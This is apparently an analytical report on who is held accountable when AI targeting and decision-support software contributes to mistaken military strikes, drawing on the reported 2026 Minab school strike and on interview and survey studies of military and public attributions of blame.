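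The directive calls for training that teaches operators and commanders what a system can and cannot do in realistic conditions. This training protects civilians, but it also affects who is to blame. A captain whose instructors had warned her that the software confused family homes with command posts could not easily claim she had no reason to doubt its output. If nobody had trained her, she would have a better excuse, but the lack of training would weaken the colonel's.

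The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, which the directive adopts, call for data sources and design procedures that others can audit. Auditing a system does not necessarily preserve a record of what a particular officer saw on screen. Australia's written record of each handover of accountability shows who was in charge, but not what that person saw.

The records a headquarters keeps can determine how an inquiry judges the people involved in a strike. The usual American inquiry is named after Army Regulation 15-6. A commander appoints an officer to interview those involved, collect documents and recommend action. The inquiry is administrative, and the officer must refer any sign of a crime to criminal investigators. Just Security's *In the U.S. Strike on an Iranian School* draws on a study of more than 200 such inquiries into civilian harm. According to the study, the military relied mainly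 on its own records, rarely sought out survivors and often appointed investigators without the necessary training.

An inquiry into the captain's strike would therefore rely heavily on the headquarters' own files. If they recorded her approval but not the software's confidence score or the date of its images, the investigator would have clear evidence of her decision but little evidence of how the software contributed to it.

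### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, a US strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab during lessons. The death toll remains disputed. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports at least 168 dead, while *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (Crust News, 2026) gives the local prosecutor's final count as 156, including 120 pupils.

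The school had once stood inside a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, but satellite images show that by 2016 a wall separated the two. According to Kumar, the New York Times reported that a preliminary American inquiry had found that officers set the target coordinates using outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. Reuters found years of public online material about the school.

The US government has been slower to accept responsibility. In March, Rona's *The Iranian School Strike* (2026) said that the Pentagon had conceded responsibility, but in July the Associated Press' *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren 4 months ago* (2026) reported that the administration had yet to accept blame directly. Trump at first blamed Iran, but by June he was calling the strike a mistake that nobody had made on purpose.

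#### AI's part in the strike

*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon used the AI-powered Maven Smart System to identify priority targets in the Iran campaign. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites earlier reports that Anthropic's Claude, used inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. Neither source shows that the software chose the school as a target.

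Anonymous sources disagree about what went wrong. In March, sources told Semafor that people were at fault (*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*). In September, officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review told Bloomberg that flawed intelligence, old images, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI had contributed, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), an article in a partisan newsletter. According to The Decoder, the Los Angeles Times reported that investigators had found that a note from an intelligence analyst was missed and that computer systems did not exchange information.

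These accounts can all be partly true. Some people may have left an old entry in a database, and others may have trusted software that repeated it. But "overreliance on AI" is an anonymous summary of an unpublished report, and it leaves unclear what the software displayed and to whom.

CNN reported a more serious allegation against individuals. Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* cites sources who said that senior commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence on potential targets was badly out of date. Two of the sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets. If this is true, those commanders could not claim that a machine had misled them without warning. Ignoring a known warning is also much closer to recklessness than failing to notice an error. The Pentagon has not published findings that confirm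 or refute the allegation.

#### Investigations and consequences

A general from outside US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs operations in the region, led the administrative inquiry and submitted findings in April, which CENTCOM then held. An official told CNN that the failures went back years and needed further examination. According to Crust News, Bloomberg reported in October that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told staff the report would not be published until after the November elections. By early December, there was no sign that the Pentagon had released it.

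The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran reached a harsher conclusion in September. According to Crust News, it found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed a war crime, and said the failure to update the database "went beyond mere negligence". The State Department said the mission's report was not credible. The mission cannot convict individuals, which only a court can do.

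That month, witnesses also told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, Oliverio reported. Meanwhile, CENTCOM tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to check intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). If that software approves a bad target, the officer who relies on it will have to explain a second system's error.

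As of early December 2026, no public report had identified anyone the military had disciplined over Minab. Most of the visible pressure has been on political leaders and the state. A Senate committee voted to limit Hegseth's travel funds until he released the investigation, according to Amnesty International USA. *Hegseth vows to keep fighting from Pentagon, defends Iran war* (Stewart, 2026) describes efforts in Congress to impeach him. *In ‘Pioneering’ Case, Iran War Victims Ask Court to Declare Trump Assault* (Common Dreams, 2026) reports that relatives of people killed in the war have asked an American court to declare it unconstitutional. Iran's government says it has submitted evidence about the school to courts in the United States and four European countries, according to *Iran says lawsuits filed in US, four European countries over US attack* (2026), from the state broadcaster Press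 TV.

### What a serving officer could infer

An American officer in the captain's position could reasonably expect not to go to prison for an honest mistake. She would need to worry more about skipping a check she had a duty to make or ignoring a warning she saw. The software's recommendation would help explain why she believed the target was valid, but not why she left the log unopened.

Her career would be harder to predict. Officials disciplined people after the Belgrade and Kunduz strikes but nobody after Kabul, although the attackers had misidentified the target in all three. An officer could not work out her chances of being disciplined from the number of dead or the seriousness of the error. Her superiors' attitude would matter too. Hegseth has denounced "stupid" rules of engagement, and Kumar cites a ProPublica finding that his Pentagon dismantled 90 per cent of its civilian harm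 mitigation teams. An officer might take this as a sign that the present leadership will forgive a strike that kills civilians, but she would also have fewer specialists to help her avoid one.

That reassurance might not last, because a later administration could reopen a case this one had set aside. Military prosecutors generally have five years to charge dereliction of duty, and murder has no time limit. A foreign court could also interpret recklessness more broadly than an American one. The colonel's exposure would depend on whether an inquiry looked beyond the last approval.

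She would also be judging from an unrepresentative set of cases. The Pentagon does not routinely publish its inquiries, and the study Just Security describes used ones obtained through freedom of information requests. Reprimands are often private, so she might hear only a rumour if an officer in the next brigade lost a promotion after trusting the same software.

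## What commanders and operators say about who will be held to account

Officers may have firm views about who will be held to account for a machine's mistake, even if they know only rumours and a few famous cases. Researchers have asked military personnel in the Netherlands, Estonia and the United States about AI and autonomous weapons. Some asked who is or should be responsible in general, and others asked how much people trusted a system. None of these studies reports what respondents thought would happen to them personally after a wrong strike.

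### The studies and their questions

The most recent interviews are the eleven about autonomous weapons in the Dutch army reported in Schipper's (2025) master's thesis at Radboud University, *Ethical Oversight Under Fire*. Ten were with commanders, defence ministry policymakers, legal advisers and military AI specialists. The eleventh was with a Ukrainian drone commander, whose comments came from a related study.

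*Military AI and autonomous weapon systems* (Pekarev, 2024), a doctoral dissertation at the University of Tartu, includes interviews with 18 Estonian military personnel, 14 of them officers ranging from second lieutenant to lieutenant general. Pekarev also ran six focus groups with 53 civilians, whose views reflect public opinion rather than what soldiers expect.

Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues collected questionnaires at exercises and online for the US Army's armaments centre in New Jersey (*Soldier Perspectives in AI and Autonomous Systems*, 2025). Lushenko's survey of war college officers measured only trust.

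| Study | Who answered, and when | What the researchers asked | What the answers measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schipper | 11 people, ten of them from or close to the Dutch armed forces; thesis dated August 2025 | Whether anyone gives account for faulty behaviour by autonomous weapons, to which body and how | Responsibility in general |
| Pekarev | 18 Estonian military personnel, July to September 2021 | Who would be responsible if the use of autonomous weapons led to war crimes | Responsibility in general |
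| Mezzacappa and colleagues | Mostly American soldiers, December 2023 to September 2024 | 15 open questions on lethal autonomous weapons (88 replies) and 10 statements about robots (140 replies) | Acceptance and required accuracy; no published result on responsibility |
| Lushenko | Nearly 100 senior American officers, October 2023 | How far they would trust an AI technology used in an imagined war | Trust |

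Most of these questions concern weapons that choose their own targets, while the captain's software only advises her. The Dutch army was still experimenting with autonomy, so its interviewees were largely discussing hypothetical failures.

### The person who gives the order

The Estonian interviewees gave the clearest answer, agreeing that the commander who orders the use of an autonomous weapon should be held to account for what it does, not the engineer, the manufacturer or the state. They regarded a soldier who carries out the order as an instrument, much like the machine. They also accepted that AI's unpredictable behaviour could make anyone's intent hard to prove, and wanted rules that settled responsibility before a failure occurred.

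The interviewees' answer concerns who *should* be responsible. An officer can believe that the commander should be held responsible and still expect the army to protect the commander and punish a lieutenant. The question was also about war crimes, so if an honest mistake is not a crime, their answer does not show who, if anyone, would lose a career over one.

Pekarev reports a consensus but doesn't say how many interviewees agreed, so it is hard to tell how firmly each person held the view. He also measured how often certain words occurred together in the transcripts, and found a weak correlation of 0.21 between "responsible" and "command", but people can use both words and still disagree. Ten of the 18 interviewees had no thorough understanding of robotics or AI, and all of them spoke before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine made drones and AI a familiar part of war.

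Most of the interviewees were officers, so many were accepting responsibility on behalf of their own group, which makes their answer more credible than if they had assigned responsibility to others. But armies also teach officers to give this answer, and the interviewers came from a research group at the Estonian Military Academy. An officer who privately expected the army to find a scapegoat might not have told them.

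The Estonian view is harder to apply to the captain's headquarters. Somebody has to order the use of an autonomous weapon, and that order is usually easy to identify. With decision support there may be two decisions, the colonel's to authorise the software and the captain's to approve the strike. Each could accept the Estonian view and expect the other to be held to account.

The Dutch interviewees were less sure that anyone would be held to account. One listed who might be responsible, from the programmers and the company to the commander who deployed the system, and added that a single weapon might run software from several companies. Another imagined a Patriot battery shooting down an airliner by itself. He thought a court could then order the state to pay reparations but could do little else, and the programmer would go free. A third objection was that criminal law depends on retribution,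 and neither a company nor a machine can suffer.

These remarks describe a responsibility gap, and an officer who took them literally might expect little blame. But the same group of interviewees gave the commander a serious duty before the weapon is used. One military expert said a trained commander who knows his system is obliged to judge whether autonomy is necessary and suitable for the situation. Together, the interviews suggest that a commander must answer for the decision to deploy, but that nobody is sure who answers for what the system does afterwards.

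### What the commander could have known

Several Dutch interviewees linked blame to foresight. One expert said it makes no sense to hold people to account for a failure they could not have known about. Schipper concludes that a commander's responsibility depends on the system behaving predictably. By this reasoning, a captain who had no warning that her software was wrong could expect little blame.

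Others thought that ensuring the machine's reliability was not the commander's job. A technical manager said that the ministry's materiel organisation should test whether a neural network performs well, as it does for conventional weapons. Another interviewee accepted that no organisation can guarantee a system's performance, but argued that good testing would mean "the soldier in the field can rely on it". If the captain believed this, she would have a reason to follow the software, because she would expect investigators to trace its mistakes to the people who tested it.

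That belief would be less comforting if the software showed how uncertain its identifications were. Recognition systems usually attach a confidence score to each object they detect. One interviewee said that people tend to say either that something is an enemy or that they do not know, whereas a machine gives a number that is hard to interpret. The Dutch specialists could not say what a score of 0.95 meant for the risk of a wrong identification. They also struggled to decide whether a system should need a score of 97 or 99 per cent before firing.

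An official threshold would change when an officer could expect to be blamed. If the minimum were 97 per cent, the captain could cite the rule to defend approving a strike at 98, but she would have to explain approving one at 95. Without a threshold, an investigator who knew that the building was a home could treat almost any score below 100 as a warning she had ignored. The interviewees discussed thresholds as a technical and ethical problem, and this consequence for blame is an inference from what they said.

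One safeguard that interviewees suggested could also increase the operator's exposure to blame. A former commander who now works in industry proposed that a system should hold fire and refer the target to a person when its confidence is too low. The operator would then receive the cases in which an error is most likely, and another interviewee warned that people can also find such targets hard to identify. If the machine handled the easy targets and the operator decided the doubtful ones, most of the recorded errors might be hers, even if her judgment was better than the machine's.

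Schipper comes closest to reporting that commanders expect unfair blame. In discussing his results, he writes that commanders risk having to answer for misuse that was not their direct responsibility, and that they say they will use autonomous weapons only if they find them reliable. The first claim is his summary, and none of the interviewees he quotes says it. If commanders had said it themselves, it would be strong evidence that they expected to become crumple zones.

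One quoted speaker imagined being at fault. Discussing neural networks that recognise military equipment, the speaker worried that a school bus might have the same headlights as a certain tank, and said, "I wouldn't want to be the technician" who had trained that system. The speaker may have feared an inquiry, guilt or both, but was talking about the technician's position, not the commander's.

### Reporting when punishment is possible

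The Dutch interviewees said more about the fear of consequences when discussing operations without AI. A commander must write an after-action report on every engagement. An officer of the military police, the Koninklijke Marechaussee, forwards it to the public prosecutor, who can open a criminal investigation. If that happens, the defence ministry must stop its own inquiry.

Interviewees said that a strike that kills civilians can be lawful if the target was military and everyone followed the procedures. They said a strike based on a mistaken identification can be unlawful even if no one meant to commit a crime, and may lead to administrative or policy changes. Deliberate or disproportionate attacks, they said, go to the prosecutors. A military lawyer said that any soldier might take a shot he should not have taken, and that this was acceptable as long as it did not become excessive.

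From that lawyer's account alone, a Dutch officer would expect the system to forgive an honest error, but other interviewees described colleagues who seemed less confident. One said soldiers may feel that a truthful report means "turning in a comrade". Another said people remember events selectively, "especially when there is possible punishment in play". Schipper adds that the pressure is greatest when admitting a mistake could bring discipline or damage the unit's reputation.

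Schipper gives the example of the Dutch air strike on Hawija, Iraq, in 2015, which killed civilians. The first reports recorded collateral damage as "none", although "unknown" would have been more accurate, and an interviewee asked why. Schipper suspects that someone was trying to avoid scrutiny. The entry alone doesn't prove this, since someone might have written "none" out of habit or overconfidence.

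These comments show that some Dutch personnel believe the prospect of punishment affects what soldiers write and remember. They describe other people's behaviour, and no interviewee admits to having changed a report. Still, they are more relevant to the captain's case than the debate about who is responsible for a robot. If she expected punishment, it might first affect her account of the strike rather than her decision to approve it. She might write that she had relied on the software when she had hardly looked at it.

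Interviewees hoped that machines would make such accounts easier to check. An autonomous system needs sensors, so it can record what it detected and when, and investigators can replay the mission in a simulation. One interviewee thought this was more transparent than human testimony because a log has no bias or reticence. But some weapons destroy themselves and their data along with the target, so interviewees proposed sending a second drone to film the attack.

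They mostly discussed these records as a way to help investigators, though for the captain a log could be used either in her defence or as evidence against her.

The Dutch ministry has tried to make honest reporting safer by adding moral dilemmas to training exercises and opening confidential channels outside the chain of command, including through the Veterans Institute. Schipper reports no evidence on whether these changes have altered what soldiers expect. His eleven interviewees were specialists chosen for their knowledge, and several had helped develop autonomous systems. He warns that they may have presented their institution's view. A corporal who operates drones might have described the reporting system differently.

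### What the American surveys leave out

Mezzacappa and colleagues set out to ask, among other questions, whether the operator, the commander or the programmer who wrote the targeting algorithm is responsible for an autonomous weapon's actions. Their published summary contains no count or finding on that question, and the free-text answers are in appendices that the paper does not include.

Even a full count would show only whom soldiers considered responsible. Comparing commanders with operators would also be difficult, because the researchers could collect little information about who the respondents were. The researchers concluded that future questionnaires should be simpler, distinguish semi-autonomous from fully autonomous weapons, and ask about systems that soldiers have used.

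The published results show how much assurance soldiers wanted before relying on a machine. Opinions on lethal autonomous weapons ranged from never using them to accepting AI decisions at every stage of an attack. Many respondents wanted an emergency stop, and some wanted the system to identify friendly forces and civilians perfectly. In a smaller questionnaire, 22 soldiers said an AI would have to be, on average, between 70 and 80 per cent confident before they acted on its output.

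The captain's 69 per cent estimate that the building was a command post would be just too low for the average respondent. The comparison is loose because the soldiers were judging a score that the machine reported, not their own estimate. The questionnaire also could not distinguish between the soldiers' reasons for their thresholds. A soldier might insist on 80 per cent to spare civilians, to avoid wasting ammunition or to have a defence at an inquiry.

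Lushenko's experiment has the same limitation, although it was better designed to show what changes officers' minds. The officers rated war scenarios that varied at random in how many civilians died, how much autonomy the system had and whether American or international rules governed it, among other features. Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

International rules raised the average trust rating by about 0.09 compared with no rules. American rules worked about as well, with an average rating of 0.66 against 0.67 for international ones. The number of civilian deaths had a much larger effect, with the highest level lowering trust by about 0.31.

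One possible explanation is that officers expect regulation to protect them. Lushenko suggests that broad international oversight could spread accountability for civilian deaths, and that approval by Congress may "help shield commanders from blame when accidents happen". If he is right, officers who fear an inquiry would feel safer with a system that someone more senior has endorsed.

His data give this idea little support. The scenarios did not vary whether Congress had approved the technology. He found that officers who favoured congressional approval tended to trust AI more, but the difference met only the loosest of his thresholds for statistical significance. These officers may also differ from their colleagues in many other ways. The evidence for an effect of regulation is stronger, because the experiment varied regulation at random, but officers may also have taken regulation as a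 sign that someone had tested the system and checked that it was lawful.

The officers' written comments are mostly about lawfulness. One officer trusted American oversight but also wanted international oversight to make sure the technology complied with international law. Another, whose comment also appears in an earlier Modern War Institute article on the survey, raised accountability, wanting more than 95 per cent precision from "strike systems without a human to hold accountable". The Estonian interviewees would say that the commander who gave the order is always accountable. The American officer seems to have thought that using a machine could leave nobody accountable, and wanted greater accuracy to make up for it.

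### Using a system without trusting it

Lushenko notes that senior officers may have to adopt AI because political and military leaders tell them to. One of his respondents wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is," but accepted that it would be a large part of the future. Such an officer could approve a system or follow its advice while doubting that it works.

Expected blame might explain why, since the captain too could follow software she distrusted to have a defence. The pressure is stronger when superiors have chosen the system, because an officer who rejects it has to justify himself, and if soldiers then die, he can expect to be told that the machine might have saved them. A fearful officer could therefore rely on a machine more than a confident officer would.

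Nobody has tested whether officers use AI they distrust because they expect to be blamed for refusing. They might also use it out of obedience, because they think an unreliable system is better than none, or because they worry that China will gain an advantage. Lushenko's survey cannot separate these explanations because he did not ask officers whether they would use the technology anyway or what they thought would happen if they refused.

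Rank might matter too. According to the Modern War Institute article, in November 2023 he gave the survey to nearly 500 cadets training to become American officers. The cadets trusted AI more than the senior officers did and were more willing to accept systems that misidentified targets, especially if the systems contributed a great deal to the mission. He links the difference to generation. Experience could also play a part, since a colonel has probably seen an inquiry end a colleague's career and a cadet has not, but the survey had no question about that.

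Research in other armed forces has similar gaps. Lushenko cites a study of senior British officers at a staff college, which found that they weighed much the same factors when judging military AI. Researchers have also surveyed more than 800 Australian officer cadets and midshipmen. According to the Modern War Institute article, existing work on Australian and Korean soldiers describes their attitudes without testing what causes them. Such a survey could record whom soldiers hold responsible, but not show whether that belief makes them more or less willing to rely on AI.

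The later paper *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares 236 West Point cadets, surveyed in May 2025, with 702 members of the public in nine countries. It provides some evidence that the cadets had a better sense of AI's benefits and risks than civilians of similar age and education. It examines whether people rely on AI too much or too little, which expected blame might influence. A Dutch experiment examined how people assign blame for errors involving drones, and Belgian researchers had military participants rate how responsible they felt. A limited search found no later survey that asks military personnel directly what blame they expect for themselves.

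Such a question would not be hard to write. Researchers could describe the captain's building and ask officers what they think would happen to them if they approved the strike and it killed a family, and what would happen if they rejected the software's advice and the command post directed an attack that killed soldiers. Comparing the answers would show which mistake they considered safer for themselves. The replies would have to be anonymous, and preferably go to someone outside the army, since an officer who expects to take the blame for a colonel's software has good reason not to tell the colonel's colleagues.

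## Whom observers blame when a person and a machine err together

An officer's fear of blame is accurate only if other people would blame her. Researchers can partly test this by describing an accident to members of the public, varying how much the machine did, and asking how much blame each party deserves. If the public usually puts most of the blame on the operator, the officer has grounds to expect to become a "crumple zone", a person who absorbs blame for a machine's errors, at least in public opinion.

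### Blame falls as the machine takes over

Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025), in *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, ran three survey experiments on a representative sample of the American public. They varied the machine's autonomy between full human and full machine control, and asked how much people blamed the drone operator when a mistake killed civilians. People blamed the operator less when the machine had more autonomy.

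The public also trusted the operator less as the machine's autonomy grew, while trust in the system's reliability hardly changed. So people seem to have excused the operator because the operator had less to do with the decision, rather than because the machine looked more dependable.

This evidence suggests that the public would blame an officer more for a decision made with decision support than for one made by an autonomous weapon. The captain makes the formal decision herself, which puts her near the human end of the scale, where the public blames operators most. But if she has four minutes and a queue of other targets, she may have much less real control than formal authority. The finding doesn't show whether her control or her authority would matter more to the public.

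*In the loop, out of sync* (2026), a conference abstract, reports an experiment in which 260 people read about a hospital's AI triage system that wrongly gave low priority to a patient, who then died. Some read that a nurse had to authorise each of the system's decisions, others that she stepped in only when necessary, and others that she had no control once the system was running.

Participants held the nurse about equally responsible whether she authorised every decision or merely supervised, but far less responsible when she had no control. The gap was more than 1.39 standard deviations, and researchers usually call 0.8 large. An officer who can veto a machine's choices should therefore not expect much less blame than one who approves each target. The decline that Zwald and colleagues found may likewise occur mostly when the operator can no longer stop the strike, though a hospital queue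 is too different from a drone strike to settle the point.

### When both are at fault

The captain may have made her own error, such as not opening the drone operator's log, while the software made another. Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, studied cases in which a person and a machine acted independently and both contributed to the harm. Across three studies, 628 people judged examples from driving, medicine and military decision-making, which varied in whether an agent broke a norm.

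In the first two studies, participants blamed the agent that had broken the norm more than the one that had not, whether the offender was a person or a machine. In the third study, the more participants blamed one agent, the less they blamed the other, and this also held for both people and machines.

If the same pattern applied to the captain, outsiders would blame her less after learning that the software had relied on old images, and would blame the software less after learning that she had ignored the log.

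But the triage researchers found no such trade-off in a second experiment, with 520 people, which also varied whether the system met a standard for meaningful human control known as "track and trace". A system meets the standard if it responds to the reasons that people would consider decisive, and if its behaviour can be traced to at least one person who understands its abilities, limits and likely effects. When the system failed the standard, participants' ratings of the nurse's responsibility barely changed, but they held the IT staff who designed the system and the hospital board that commissioned it more responsible. These two effects were small, explaining about 2 and 3 per cent of the variation in ratings.

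The two results may differ because the people and machines that Meier and colleagues described acted independently, so a fault in one was no reason to blame the other. The nurse was there to catch the system's mistakes, so each one she missed also counted as hers. The captain is in the same position as the nurse, so if this explanation is right, proof that the colonel had bought bad software would increase the colonel's blame but only slightly reduce the captain's.

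Research on cars has similar findings. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018) covers cars in which a person and a machine share control, with one driving and the other able to intervene. When the one driving made a mistake and the other failed to correct it, participants blamed the human more than the machine. The difference arose because participants blamed the machine less when it shared control with a person. Its average blame rating was 75.6 when the car was fully autonomous, 59.5 when the machine drove and a person supervised, and 48.5 when the person drove and the machine supervised.

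The machine therefore received less blame when a human supervised it, much as Elish's theory would predict. But the ratings concern a civilian crash, and blame has different consequences for a driver than for an officer.

### Whether blame moves up to the commander

*Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (Kneer and Christen, 2024) reports an experiment that adapts Sparrow's thought experiment about a machine that commits a war crime. General Smith sends an aircraft to attack an enemy factory, but the pilot bombs a column of surrendering soldiers, killing them all. In half the versions the pilot was an experienced human called Woods, and in the other half it was an AI system called EMEX2 that could make its own decisions. The 307 participants, from the United States, Japan and Germany, rated on a seven-point scale how morally responsible the pilot and the general were.

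Participants held the human pilot more responsible than the AI, by 0.62 standard deviations in the United States, 0.80 in Japan and 1.22 in Germany. They also held the general more responsible if he had sent the AI, by 0.58 to 0.73 standard deviations depending on the country. In the United States and Germany, they held him responsible for the AI's crime but did not clearly do so for the human pilot's. The average responsibility they assigned to the pilot and general together was about the same whether the pilot was a human or an AI.

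Outsiders therefore shift only some of a pilot's responsibility to a commander who replaces the pilot with a machine, and they assign the rest to the machine. Participants still held the human pilot more responsible than the general who had sent the AI.

The comparison fits the captain's colonel only loosely. The pilot committed a deliberate crime, whereas the captain would be making a mistake. There was also no officer between the general and the machine. In a headquarters where an officer like the captain approves each strike, that officer might receive much of the responsibility that participants gave to Smith.

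A laboratory experiment with real money suggests that delegating a decision to a machine can reduce punishment for a bad outcome. In *Hiding Behind Machines* (2021), researchers at a German university let participants make a decision themselves or delegate it, to a human agent in one group and to a machine in the other. Participants also decided how much to add to or deduct from a decision-maker's payment. People whose machine caused a bad outcome were punished less than people who caused it themselves, but delegating to another person did not reduce punishment.

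This seems to conflict with the general's case, in which he was held more responsible when he sent a machine than when he sent a man. The nature of the subordinate's act may explain the difference. Woods chose to commit a war crime, which gave participants an obvious person to blame instead of his superior. The human agents in the laboratory produced a bad outcome without committing a crime. A colonel whose staff make honest mistakes may be closer to the laboratory case, though the stakes there were small and the setting was not military.

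In the same experiment, about as many people delegated to the machine as to the human agent, even though only delegating to the machine led to a lighter penalty. The researchers inferred that avoiding blame was not the main reason people delegated. Participants may not have expected the lighter penalty, or may not have cared about it.

### Blaming the drone

Outsiders could also spare the operator by blaming the machine. Verdiesen, Santoni de Sio and Dignum (2019), in *Moral Values Related to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, described a hypothetical drone strike to 239 staff of the Dutch defence ministry (149 military and 90 civilian) and 294 civilians recruited through an online work platform. In the scenario, an armed drone protecting a supply convoy near Mosul in Iraq detects a vehicle approaching at high speed with four people and what look like large weapons inside. It identifies the driver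 as a known insurgent and attacks, killing all four people and five children playing near the road.

Participants read one of three versions. The drone was human-operated in one and autonomous in the other two, one of which also described how it weighed its options before deciding to attack. Participants then rated their agreement with several statements from 0 to 100. The statement about blame was "The drone is to blame for the action."

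| Average agreement that the drone was to blame | Human-operated drone | Autonomous drone | Autonomous drone that weighs its options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch defence staff | 23 | 15 | 18 |
| Civilians | 29 | about 50 | about 50 |

The statement does not mention the crew, so the results do not measure how much anyone blamed an operator. Defence staff mostly rejected the statement in every version, but they rejected it least for the human-operated drone, which surprised the researchers. Perhaps some respondents took "the drone" to include the people flying it, in which case the extra blame was partly meant for the crew. But the gap is only five to eight points, and the researchers did not test whether the differences were statistically significant.

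The low figures for the autonomous drone fit what the Estonian officers said in their interviews, that the machine is an instrument and the commander who orders its use must answer for it. The civilians came much closer to accepting the idea of blaming a drone, at about the midpoint of the scale. The researchers warned against comparing the two groups directly. They had recruited the defence staff through emails that about 40 military personnel forwarded to colleagues, and 227 of the 239 staff were men.

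Other experiments confirm that many civilians will blame a machine. In *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2023), students judged an AI or a railway worker who had to choose whether to divert a runaway trolley. They gave the AI 44 points of blame out of 100 and the worker 32. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) describes a case closer to shared error, in which a user asks an AI system to make money and it does so by hacking bank accounts. Participants blamed the AI more than the user and thought it better able to foresee the harm.

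That user had set a harmless goal and had no say in the method, whereas the captain would know exactly which building she was about to destroy. Outsiders seem most willing to blame a machine when it has chosen the harmful act itself, and software that only recommends a strike leaves that choice to the captain.

### Following wrong advice and overriding right advice

Few of these experiments compare the two mistakes that the captain could make. The study of shared-control cars comes closest, because a person who fails to correct the machine's mistake resembles an officer who follows bad advice, and a person who takes over needlessly and causes a crash resembles one who overrides good advice. When one party took over needlessly, only that party had erred, and participants blamed it about equally whether it was a person (53.4) or a machine (49.8). The human therefore received no special penalty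 for overruling a machine that was right, but had nobody to share the blame with.

Outsiders may blame a human operator more for holding back than for striking, one experiment suggests. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* describes an experiment in which participants judged a human drone pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI agent that had to either launch or cancel a strike. Launching would stop a terrorist attack but risk a child's life, while cancelling would protect the child but risk the attack. Participants blamed the human pilot far more for cancelling than for launching, but blamed the artificial agents about equally for either choice.

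The finding should worry an officer who thinks holding fire is always the safer choice for her. But the pilot was not overriding a machine's recommendation, and participants judged a hard moral choice rather than a factual mistake about a building. They might have answered differently if they had learned that the target was a family home. Researchers have studied the question about advice more directly in medicine, by asking jurors to judge doctors who use AI.

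### The most exposed operator

Outsiders are most likely to blame an operator who has the power to approve or stop the strike and has also broken a rule. The evidence about power, on which the drone surveys and the triage experiment had consistent results, is stronger than the evidence about rule-breaking, which comes mostly from cases in which person and machine acted separately. The captain who approves a strike without opening the log meets both conditions. An officer who launched an autonomous weapon hours earlier, after every required check, meets neither, so outsiders would be more likely to blame the machine or the commander who chose it.

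Someone in the captain's position can therefore reasonably fear public blame, but it is much less clear what the public would want done to her. In June 2022, researchers surveyed 999 American adults for *Algorithmic Aversion?*, an article in Security Studies. Participants read about a UN-backed force fighting Boko Haram insurgents in Nigeria and chose whether its commander should use a remote-controlled or an autonomous drone to attack a suspected training camp in a village.

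Participants chose between two drones, one of them autonomous. One group was told that both drones were equally likely to mistake civilians for insurgents. Another group was told this too, and also that officers in the chain of command had a duty to minimise the risk and would be held accountable if the strike unlawfully killed civilians. The two groups, 391 people in all, chose the autonomous drone about equally often. When participants explained their choices in their own words, they rarely mentioned responsibility.

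When asked directly in a separate survey of 1,037 Americans, 57 per cent thought it was harder to assign legal accountability for civilian deaths caused by an autonomous drone than for those caused by a remote-controlled one, and 55 per cent said the same of moral responsibility. Yet those who thought so were no less willing to support using the autonomous drone. The researchers suggest some people may assume that someone will answer for the deaths whichever drone the commander uses.

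Accuracy mattered far more. A separate group of participants guessed that the risk of hitting the wrong target was about 55 per cent for the autonomous drone and 37 per cent for the remote-controlled one. In the main experiment, people became much more willing to choose the autonomous drone when they learned that it was slightly less likely to make this mistake. A commander who could show that his system made fewer errors than his staff could probably defend himself better in public than one who could only say that somebody was accountable.

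The experiment measured which drone people preferred, so it cannot show how harshly they would judge an officer after a wrong strike. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* also warns that most such experiments use American respondents, and often "terrorist" targets, which may inflate approval. Respondents who had pictured a family at the target might have cared more about who would be held responsible for the strike.

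Commanders, not the public, decide whether to investigate and reprimand, and service members sit on the panels that judge courts-martial. They have to establish the facts first, whereas survey respondents read a short account of who did what.

Public anger can influence these decisions through politicians and the press, but it does not always hurt the operator, as the Vincennes and Minab cases showed. The captain's superiors might also be stricter than the public about an unopened log and more forgiving of an honest mistake.

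## How responsible military users feel when a machine advises them

Outsiders may blame a captain for a mistaken strike that she feels only partly responsible for, because software chose the building and she only agreed. Researchers at Belgium's Royal Military Academy have studied this sense of responsibility by having cadets and officers play drone operators with and without a machine's help. Participants felt less responsible when they had help, but still largely responsible. The researchers did not ask what participants thought would happen to them after a mistake, so the experiments measured felt responsibility, not expected blame.

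### Ratings and time estimates

The simplest way to measure how responsible people feel is to ask them. The Belgian researchers had participants mark a point on a scale from -100 ("not at all responsible") to 100 ("fully responsible"). The answers are easy to interpret, but people may choose ones that make them look good. A cadet, for example, may mark a high number because they think a good officer would feel responsible.

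Psychologists use *intentional binding* as an indirect measure of the sense of agency, the feeling of causing something by one's own action. A participant presses a key, hears a tone a fraction of a second later and estimates the delay. People judge the delay to be shorter when they pressed the key deliberately than when something else moved their finger, such as a magnetic pulse to the brain. If someone judges a delay of 500 milliseconds to be 350, the binding is 150 milliseconds. Psychologists treat stronger binding as a sign of a stronger sense of agency.

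Feeling that one caused a tone is very different from feeling answerable for a death. Self-reports and indirect measures of agency can also disagree. In a University of East Anglia study, *Working with an Online Artificial Partner*, people who worked with an artificial agent reported less control, but the indirect measure showed a stronger sense of agency.

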